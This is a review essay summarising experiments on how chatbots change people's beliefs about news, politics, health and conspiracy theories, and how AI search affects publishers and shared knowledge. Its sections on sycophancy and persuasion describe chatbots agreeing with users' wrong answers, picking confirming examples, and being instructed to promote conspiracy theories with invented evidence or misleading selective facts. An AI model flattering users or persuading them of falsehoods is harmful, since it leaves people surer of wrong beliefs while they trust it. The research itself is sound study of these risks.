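*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news items with pictures were real or AI-generated, and discussed them with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. The discussions improved their accuracy by an average of 21%. But when they judged new items without the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start.

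The chatbot's mistakes are unlikely to explain this decline, because the researchers tested it on 55 items and removed the six it misjudged before the study began. People may instead have become used to letting the chatbot judge items for them. But each unaided test included only four new items per person, and the items may have been harder in some weeks than in others. The study also compared people's scores with their own earlier ones, so they may just have been getting tired of the study. Showing that chatbots weaken people's judgement would require a larger trial with a group that never used the chatbot.

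Losing some ability to judge news unaided would matter less if people always had an accurate chatbot available and remembered to ask it. But they may not think to check claims they see while scrolling, and the chatbot may be wrong. None of these experiments follows ordinary chatbot use over many months, so they can't show how often these problems occur.

### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree partly because they compare chatbots with different things. Jaidka and colleagues' control group got no help, while many of Bean and colleagues' controls used the NHS website. A chatbot can easily do better than no help but worse than another source, as the assistant in *Althea* did.

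How much the user has to contribute also matters. A California voter could type in a quiz question and get the relevant passage from the guide, but a person with a headache has to know which symptoms to mention and then choose among several possible causes. Better models will probably help most with tasks like the voter's, because much of the difficulty in diagnosing a headache is in what the user has to do.

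The way people ask questions may help explain why chatbots and search engines produced such similar results in the UK trial and in Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's study. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people tend to ask narrow questions that reflect what they already believe, and that both Google and ChatGPT give narrow answers. Someone who looks up the dangers of nuclear power will mostly read about its dangers with either tool.

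The studies also measured different outcomes. A person could rate every statement in the UK trial correctly and still write the kind of thin advice that Melumad and Yun describe. The effects on confidence also varied. Participants in Jaidka and Furniturewala's experiment became more confident after using a chatbot, but those in India in Jaidka and colleagues' later study became less confident. This may be because the earlier chatbot helped people work through the news, while the later one challenged them with evidence against a claim.

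Finally, the results of these trials depend on how often the chatbot was right, and most of them cannot show separately what happens when it is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who considered themselves more familiar with the subject were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Feeling knowledgeable may therefore do little to protect people from a chatbot's mistakes.

The UK trial deserves the most weight on simple political facts, because it compared real chatbots with a realistic alternative and measured both true and false beliefs. The medical trial is a better guide to questions whose answers depend on what users say about themselves. Both trials used models from 2024, and the only comparison here with a GPT-5 model did not measure accuracy. The table lists the main results.

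| Study | Participants and comparison | Model | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, main trial | 1,147 in the UK; chatbot or search engine | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral | Difference in discernment 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) | Too imprecise to establish equivalence |
| Luettgau and colleagues, special instructions | 1,711 in the UK; flattering or persuasive chatbot, or ordinary one | GPT-4o | Difference in discernment 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12) | Instructions concerned opinions, not facts |
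| Ash and colleagues | 1,463 California voters; chatbot or voter guide | GPT-4o mini | In-depth answers up 13.7 points; no difference after a week | First quiz was open-book |
| *The News with ChatGPT* | 921 in the US and India; news from GPT-4o or Google, as list or chat | GPT-4o search, Llama 3.1 chatbot | More reported learning, lower discernment | Published results conflict |
| Melumad and Yun | Over 10,000; ChatGPT or Google | ChatGPT | Shallower knowledge, less informative advice | Did not test for false beliefs |
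| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | 194, mostly in South Africa; chatbot or search engine | GPT-5 mini | 2.8 new arguments against 2.6 | Small; did not check accuracy |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 in the UK; chatbot or usual sources | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Worse at naming conditions, no difference in choosing what to do | Invented patients |
| Jaidka and colleagues | About 2,200 in three countries; chatbot, text, links or no help | Llama 3.1 | Discernment up 0.1 standard deviations; gone after a week | Tiny effect |
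| Rani and colleagues | 67 people over a month; with and without chatbot | GPT-4o | 21% better with help; 15.3% worse alone by week four | Few people and few test items |

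## Chatbots that flatter users, lean politically or are told to persuade

In most of the experiments so far, the chatbots were not told to favour any conclusion, and their wrong answers were mistakes. A chatbot can also move beliefs away from the evidence by agreeing with what the user already thinks, by showing a political slant from its training, or by following an operator's instruction to persuade. In the UK trial, instructions to flatter or persuade had no clear effect on knowledge of political facts. Effects were larger in experiments that measured other things, such as certainty or belief in conspiracy theories.

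### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It arises partly because companies train their models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites two sets of tests of how often chatbots are sycophantic. In one, users suggested a wrong answer, for example by saying "I believe the answer is X", and models from seven families agreed 64% of the time on average. In the other, researchers counted 58% of responses to medical and mathematical questions as sycophantic, but models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 15% of cases. The 58% seems to include cases where models corrected their own mistakes after a user objected. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language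 Models on Factual Questions* (2026) notes that a model that follows a user who is right may simply be revising its answer sensibly.

In the opening formula, sycophancy makes *q*, the chance of a right answer, depend on what the user already believes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot is right 90% of the time on neutral questions but adopts the user's stated answer half the time. It will be right 95% of the time for users who start out right, but only 45% of the time for those who start out wrong. If four in five users start out right, its overall accuracy is still 85%. An audit with neutral questions would measure 90% accuracy and miss that the chatbot does worst for the people who most need correcting.

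A chatbot can also reinforce a mistaken idea without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, then in each of three rounds guessed the rule, rated their confidence and got another example from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is that they go up by two.

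Suppose a participant thinks these two rules are equally likely, and that a tenth of the sequences allowed by the true rule also go up by two (an invented figure). The participant guesses "up by two", and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. That example is ten times as likely under the wrong rule as under the true one, so a rational participant's confidence in the wrong rule rises from 50% to about 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. The participant's only error is assuming that the chatbot picked its examples without regard to the guess. If it had picked sequences of even numbers at random, nine in ten would have ruled out the guess.

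Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. If users make guesses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, and the chatbot always draws its example from the user's guess, then on average

E[p(rule | old evidence, new example)] = p(rule | old evidence)

Users as a group therefore get no closer to the truth, although each of them tends to become surer of their own guess.

In the experiment, 29.5% of people who saw random even numbers found the rule. Only 5.9% did so with GPT-5.1 when it had no instructions beyond running the game, and it raised confidence about as much as a chatbot told to confirm every guess. More people dropped out of the random group, but even if the dropouts counted as failures, that group's success rate would be roughly four times as high as the default chatbot group's. With a version told to praise participants, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse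 than the default. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the compliments. A number game is very different from a question about vaccines, but someone who asks a chatbot for signs that a medicine is harming them may get a similarly selective set of true facts.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the same mechanism in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The chatbots' one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while their validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Extreme opinions aren't necessarily inaccurate, and a disagreeable chatbot could just as easily weaken a correct belief. More troubling, people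 preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This suggests that users are unlikely to notice the problem and that a company that fixes it may lose customers.

Selective answers also affect personal disputes. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which more than 2,400 people read or received advice about conflicts with others. Sycophantic advice made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. According to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*, the researchers attribute this to the sycophantic answers mentioning the other person's point of view less often. Such disputes rarely have a right answer that can be checked, but a person who hears only their own side will probably judge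 them less well.

### A slant from training

A chatbot can also favour one side when the user has expressed no opinion. The text it learned from and its later training both reflect particular people's views, and these can affect which facts it includes in an answer and how it describes them.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects readers. The researchers gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia's account. Others read one by GPT-4o, written either with no political instructions or with instructions that produced a liberal or conservative framing. Every version was factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related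 issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries. The liberal version raised it to 3.67, and the conservative version lowered it to 3.36. Liberal framing moved readers of every ideology, while conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

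The evidence about ordinary use comes from the default summaries and is fairly weak. The difference was small, at 0.1 on a five-point scale, and the researchers found no effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Wikipedia may also have its own slant, so the comparison can't show which account was closer to neutral. The experiment also didn't measure what people believed about the events. A reader could become more sympathetic to strikes and still have an accurate picture of what happened in Seattle.

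The researchers chose events that few people know about. Karell told Dolan (2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*) that better-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect. He also suggested that small effects might accumulate over many uses. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* makes this somewhat more plausible, because people in its experiments became more biased after repeatedly using a biased AI. But they were not reading about politics or history, and outside the laboratory people also hear from other sources, which may counteract a chatbot's influence.

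Developers can also introduce a slant deliberately. Shu and colleagues give the example of xAI's Grok, which produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. The bias in those posts was obvious, but a slant in which facts a chatbot presents would be much harder to spot.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to change their minds, then answered those reasons over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the same model.

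The conversations lowered belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 16.8 points more than the control in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers found no significant rebound after ten days or two months, whereas the benefits in most of the experiments above were short-lived. Belief fell by about six points even among people who called the theory extremely important to them.

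These exact figures need some caution. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that *Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan, who summarised the problem for the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. In the corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 people instead of 2,190. The reduction is still about 20% and still lasts two months.

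The chatbot in that study had instructions to argue for the truth, or at least against a theory that was probably false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the opposite instructions. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. The instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. In the first three experiments, a fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on the same 100-point scale.

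| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the chatbots promoted theories about as effectively, on average, as they debunked them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o. In the first experiment, however, large shifts in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. 16% of people then moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

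Participants did not seem to think less of the chatbot for making misleading arguments. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, and their trust in AI rose more. They rated it as about equally unbiased in both cases. Across the four experiments, people who already trusted AI changed their beliefs more, whichever side the chatbot argued. In the formula, trust again seems to have raised both *a* and *w*.

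Corrections worked well. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below its starting level. One participant, who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, went from 49% confidence to 99% after the conversation, then down to 10% after the correction. But the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims participants had just heard. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would usually get neither a warning nor a rebuttal.

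Telling the chatbot to be accurate reduced the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds and had little effect on debunking. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the chatbot did not argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against it. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, it still raised belief by nearly two-thirds as much as the standard version, although only 6% of its claims were false. It did this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. For example, governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and mentioning this can make a secret spraying programme sound more likely. Checking such an answer claim by claim might not reveal any errors.

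Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 tried to promote a theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 63% and refused outright in 16%, and average belief fell by 14 points. All these models have since been replaced, so we can't tell from these results which current chatbots would resist such instructions. But the results show that a capable model can resist them and still debunk theories.

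People were also more reluctant to pass on the misleading arguments than to believe them. When participants wrote imaginary social media posts, debunking the theory reduced the share who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points, while promoting it raised that share by no more than about nine points with any model. If people behave this way on real social media, some false beliefs that chatbots create may spread less than the changes in private belief suggest.

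### Why more claims can mean less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which were instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, mostly with a search-enabled model whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

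Facts persuaded people better than stories or moral appeals. Chatbots told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

But the instruction to provide facts also made the chatbot's claims less accurate. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. If the totals were 25 and ten, accurate claims roughly doubled, from about 8 to 16, while inaccurate ones rose from about 2 to 9 or 10.

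This is what one would expect if a model uses its best evidence first. There may be only eight solid, well-known facts in favour of a housing policy, so a model that has to make 25 claims must use weaker or more obscure material, where it is more likely to get a figure wrong or invent one. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found some evidence that the errors are a by-product of making more claims and do not themselves persuade. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The conspiracy experiments also suggest that errors are not what persuades people. Only 41% of Claude's claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief more.

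The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers identified moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average setup made fewer than one inaccurate claim per conversation.

The experiments measured opinions, so they don't show how many of the false claims people believed or remembered. Someone who heard 16 true claims and nine false ones might well have learned more truths and more falsehoods than someone who heard ten claims in all. After a month, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained.

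Human persuaders also mislead people, so a campaign's chatbot should be compared with its canvassers and leaflets. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than experts, including world champion debaters, although typed conversations may not suit people used to speaking. Voters are harder to move on candidates than on policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The participants in all these studies had agreed to take part in a conversation, but outside a study many people would close the window when a campaign's chatbot started listing statistics.

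### Warnings against election rumours

An operator can also use persuasion to protect people from falsehoods. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that refutes false rumours before people encounter them. They recruited 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. Some received a warning, written by GPT-4o, about rumours of votes by non-citizens or of dead people on the voter rolls. The others received neutral material about voting. About nine in ten participants used a chatbot, and the rest read an article with the same information. Everyone then read two real articles that promoted the rumours.

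People who received a warning agreed with the rumours 0.32 points less than the comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 10. When 4,385 of the voters answered again after the election, the difference was 0.20. The warnings also reduced agreement with rumours on the topic they did not cover, by nearly half a point both times. Trust that the national count would be accurate rose by 0.16 points at first, but the later difference could be due to chance. By then, people knew who had won, and this affected their trust far more than the warnings had.

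These effects are small compared with those in the conspiracy experiments, partly because the chatbot followed a script and used facts the researchers supplied. More importantly, the main measure covered only false rumours, so the lower ratings may mean that participants came to distrust such reports in general, not that they got better at telling true rumours from false ones.

The article reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot, although too few people read it to rule out a modest difference. But Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Their nine-minute conversations could contain much more information than the message, whereas Linegar and colleagues gave both groups the same core material. Much of conversation's apparent advantage may therefore come from delivering more information.

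### Instructions and defaults in ordinary use

Together, these experiments suggest that chatbots are not much better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. A chatbot that can answer someone's specific reasons for doubting the moon landing can also supply new ones. Which it does depends on its instructions and on how it behaves without any.

Most people who ask a chatbot about a conspiracy theory are not using one whose operator wants them to believe it. The experiments with deceptive instructions therefore measure what the models can do, not how often they do it. In NPR's test, chatbots without such instructions debunked foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time, even though half of the questions assumed it was true. Someone who brings a well-known false story to a mainstream chatbot will probably be corrected.

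Ordinary users face a greater risk from sycophancy, because it can happen without anyone intending to mislead them. Someone who asks for evidence that a theory is true is in effect telling the chatbot to argue for it, and may take the reply as an impartial review. Asking for the best evidence on both sides should help, much as the random examples did in the number game, but people won't think to do this unless they suspect they might be wrong.

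Defaults can also change without users noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that were released under the same name seven months apart. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

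## What chatbot use replaces and what it does to publishers

Most experiments so far have measured how a chatbot changes its user's beliefs. Chatbots' effect on the public also depends on how many people use them for facts and news, and on where those people would otherwise have looked. Over several years, it may also depend on whether chatbots take readers and money from the publishers whose work they draw on.

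### How many people use chatbots for information

In the Reuters Institute's survey, the share of people using chatbots for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, but only 1% called AI their main source. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that weekly use stayed at 4% in the UK and 6% in the United States.

The keenest news readers are the most likely to use chatbots (18%, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day). They usually have other sources, so they may be more likely to notice a chatbot's mistakes, but they also have less to learn from a chatbot. Among everyone who uses chatbots for news, the most common reason is to get more depth or explanation (42%), followed by speed (39%). More users ask follow-up questions about a story (42%) than ask for the latest news (35%), which suggests that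 people often use a chatbot after reading a news article, not instead of reading one.

Far more people use chatbots to look things up than to get news. In a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, about four in ten used chatbots to search for information and 13% used them for news (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results, so summaries reach more people than chatbots do.

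Pew's 13% is about twice the Reuters Institute's US figure, probably because Pew's question was not limited to weekly use. Small differences in wording matter when most people who get news from chatbots do so only occasionally. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (August 2025) found that 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and another 16% did so rarely.

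The UK survey by Luettgau and colleagues has a similar discrepancy. They asked 2,499 eligible voters about the weeks before the 2024 election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs. But when asked where they got political information, only 9% of people named chatbots, compared with 54% for television, 36% for social media and 29% for internet search. The 13% and 9% figures are probably too low for an election held now.

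### Why it matters what a chatbot replaces

Using a chatbot instead of reading a good newspaper may make a person's beliefs less accurate, but using one instead of reading a stranger's post will probably make them more accurate. If the person still reads both the newspaper and the post, the chatbot adds a third account, which could correct a mistake or introduce one.

A simple formula gives the effect on the public:

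change in public accuracy = share of questions moved × (accuracy with the chatbot − accuracy with the old source)

Accuracy here means the chance that a person ends up with a correct belief, written as P(correct) in the opening formula. If chatbots replace several sources, the total effect is the sum of the effects of each replacement. In the invented example below, people switch to chatbots for a tenth of all their questions about public affairs.

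| What the chatbot replaces | Share of all questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy with chatbot | Change in public accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 6% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Social media feed | 2% | 60% | 80% | +0.4 points |
| Newspaper | 1% | 90% | 80% | −0.1 points |
| Not looking it up | 1% | 40% | 80% | +0.4 points |
| Total | 10% | | | +0.7 points |

If people had previously taken all of these questions to newspapers instead, the same chatbot would have lowered public accuracy by one point. The effect is small in both cases because people still take nine in ten questions to the same sources as before.

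The UK figures give a similarly small result. If the 13% of voters who used chatbots had all used them instead of a search engine, the average effect on discernment across the electorate would have been between about −0.01 and 0.02, based on the range of −0.09 to 0.13 in the main trial by Luettgau and colleagues. By comparison, doing any research produced a gain of 0.26. Even with such a small average effect, a few people could have been seriously harmed, such as those who followed bad medical advice.

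The formula also leaves out what people learn without looking for it. A newspaper reader who looks up a story about tariffs sees the other headlines on the page, while a chatbot user may see only the answer.

### What people give up when they start using chatbots

The clearest evidence concerns search engines and comes from records of home computer use. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 US households that began using chatbots in 2022 or 2023. The households' searches gradually fell by more than 20%. They searched for information less, but searched for brand names to reach particular sites as often as before.

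Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found a larger fall in searches using data from October 2024 to July 2025, when ChatGPT was gaining web search. Households searched slightly more when they started using ChatGPT, but 20 to 30 weeks later their searches had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average.

In contrast, *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people who took up chatbots visited more websites and, for a short time, searched more. People rarely used a chatbot without also using a search engine in the same browsing session. Shi and colleagues think the studies may partly describe different stages, with people first using chatbots alongside search and later replacing some searches.

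Since households choose when to start using a chatbot, these changes may have other causes. A student starting a dissertation might take up ChatGPT and search more in the same week, then do less of both after handing it in. Shi and colleagues therefore studied a change whose timing OpenAI chose. On 5 February 2025, people without accounts gained access to ChatGPT's web search. The study compared existing ChatGPT users who gained access that day with people who had used Gemini. ChatGPT use rose, but conventional searches did not detectably change overall. Among households that had searched less beforehand, searches fell by 36%. Chatbots therefore seem to replace search for some people, but the 39% figure may overstate their effect.

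There is less evidence that chatbots replace news sites or social media. Padilla and colleagues found no effect on visits to news sites, Wikipedia, Reddit or social media, though few chatbots could supply current news in 2023. Social media and video platforms have since gained news users at the same time as chatbots. Tobitt reports that 54% of people across 48 countries used these platforms for news in 2026, up three points in a year.

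Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that AI moves people towards better sources when they use it instead of scrolling through a feed. That may be true of people who make that switch, but the evidence so far suggests that most of what chatbots replace is search engine use, and the UK trial found little difference in accuracy between chatbots and search engines.

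An AI tool can also add to what people read. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 37,561 people who searched *The Washington Post*'s website in October and November 2024. Some saw an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five *Post* articles. They read fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they read 6% more articles overall.

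The researchers also report that these readers took in 69% more information on widely read topics. Most of that increase comes from counting every displayed AI answer as information consumed, whether or not anyone read it. If we count only the articles people opened, 35% of these readers reached one of the widely read topics, compared with 37% of the other group. The experiment didn't test what anyone learned. It also took place on a publisher's own site, so the extra searches led to more of that publisher's articles, which may not happen when people search with Google or ChatGPT.

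### Visits to publishers and Wikipedia

AI summaries reduce visits to other websites. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which about a thousand Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid Google's AI Overviews from some of them. The overviews came up on 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see them clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who could not, a reduction of 38%. They did not make up for this by searching more. Overall, the overviews led to roughly ten fewer website visits per hundred searches. People without the overviews were just as satisfied with their results.

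Wikipedia's traffic figures help to separate the effect of AI summaries from other causes of falling traffic. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany until 2025. From the US launch to the end of 2024, average monthly visits from search engines were about 16% lower than in the preceding five months for the English articles and 11% lower for the German ones. The English articles therefore received about 5.5% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend. A comparison with French Wikipedia gave 4.8%.

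So most of the fall in English visits also happened where there were no AI Overviews, perhaps because people search less in summer. Still, the researchers estimate that the overviews reduced visits to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month. Only about 40% of its readers are in the United States and many searches showed no overview, so the effect on searches that did show one was probably larger. Agarwal and Sen point out that something else could have reduced English traffic at the same time.

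Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Many of the ChatGPT sessions would not have led to a visit anyway, because the person wanted help with an email or a piece of code. The losses seem to fall mainly on small sites. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the study by Padilla and colleagues, people's traffic to the 500 largest websites did not decline significantly after they took up chatbots, while their traffic to the bottom quarter fell by 41.8%.

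Totals for all visitors are harder to interpret because they combine several causes. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, Wikipedia's human page views fell by about 8% over a year, but the drop became visible only when its staff found that an apparent surge of readers from Brazil was bots posing as people. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, blames both generative AI and social media. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, cites a 23% drop in visitors over three years, but that period began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

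News publishers were losing visitors before Google's AI Overviews arrived. Zhao and Berman (2025) found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that traffic to large US newspaper sites fell from early 2023, but visits from search engines held steady until May 2024 and then declined. AI Overviews are a likely cause of the decline in search visits, but Google also changed how it ranks pages in August 2024.

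The longer decline in direct and television news use is much larger than chatbots could have caused by themselves. According to Tobitt, the share of people who get news directly from publishers' sites or apps fell from 63% to 51% between 2021 and 2026, and the share who get it from television fell from 64% to 52%. Interest in news dropped by about as much. Newspapers had already lost much of their classified advertising to the web.

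### From fewer visits to less reporting

Publishers earn money from visits by showing advertisements and persuading some visitors to subscribe. If they lose enough visits, they may have to employ fewer reporters, leaving chatbots with fewer good sources. For example, if a town's only newspaper closes, a chatbot asked about the council's budget may find only the council's own press release. That would be an unintentional data void, similar to those that propagandists exploit.

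Researchers have measured the early steps of this path better than the later ones. Padilla and colleagues found that people saw fewer display advertisements after taking up chatbots. Subscriptions are not making up for the lost advertising, since the share of people paying for online news in 20 richer countries has stalled at about 17%. But Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers were cutting back on hiring journalists, and the share of publishers' job advertisements that were for editorial work rose. This is only early evidence, since publishers could still cut reporting later, or by not replacing people who leave.

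Publishers may not benefit from telling AI companies' web crawlers not to collect their pages, as about three-quarters of the top publishers had done by 2024. In the six weeks after a large publisher did this, its weekly visits fell by about 7% compared with publishers that had not. Some of the lost visits could have been from bots, but records of human browsing show a fall of similar size, though with more uncertainty. Zhao and Berman think the main reason is that chatbots stopped mentioning these publishers, so fewer people thought of going to their sites.

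Wikipedia depends on visitors in a different way, because it draws its editors and donors from its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation warns that fewer visits could mean fewer editors and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

### A model of shrinking shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how relying on AI could gradually reduce the knowledge people share. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of the person's own situation, such as when they will need their savings. Knowledge of their own situation is useless without general knowledge.

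People acquire both by making an effort to learn. Someone who works through a problem finds an answer for themselves and adds a little to what everyone knows, for instance by asking about it on a public forum. But people consider only their own benefit when deciding how much effort to make. AI gives them good advice about their own situation, so they make less effort and add less to shared knowledge.

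The stock of general knowledge, *X*, changes from one period to the next as follows:

X(next) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + λIe)]

Here *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and *λ* is how much each unit of effort adds. Σ² is how fast old knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. AI's accuracy affects *X* only by lowering *e*, because the equation has no separate term for it.

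Whether knowledge collapses depends on how strongly people cut their effort when the benefit falls. The cost of effort *e* is *e*^α/α. Knowledge can collapse if α is below 1.25, because a 1% fall in the benefit of extra effort then reduces effort by more than 4%. Suppose α is 1.2 and very little general knowledge is left. If that amount halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, but the effort people choose to make falls to less than a fifth, so the stock keeps shrinking towards zero.

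With α below 1.25, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it, as long as AI is not too accurate. As AI becomes more accurate, the society needs to start with more general knowledge to avoid collapse, and beyond some level of accuracy, general knowledge collapses no matter how much there was at the start. With α above 1.25, general knowledge shrinks as AI becomes more accurate but does not disappear.

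More accurate AI can therefore make people worse off in the long run, even though each person is right to use it. MIT's Stone Center describes the proposed remedy as a temporary moratorium on AI that gives this kind of personal advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

Some evidence supports the first part of the mechanism. In the six months after ChatGPT came out, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that programmers may still be working through the same problems in private chats or company documents. They also argue that people may use the time they save to produce and share other knowledge.

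Their main objection is that the prediction of collapse depends on how much people cut their effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured. The amount probably differs between groups. A doctor has professional reasons to keep learning, while someone who only wants to fix a printer may stop as soon as the chatbot gives an answer. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap, and argues that changing this would alter the results.

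Kallel and El Louadi also question the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. In one version of the model, AI generates new data, so some general knowledge survives even if people stop making an effort. The original assumption seems more reasonable for local news, because a chatbot can't report what a witness saw unless somebody asks the witness and publishes the answer.

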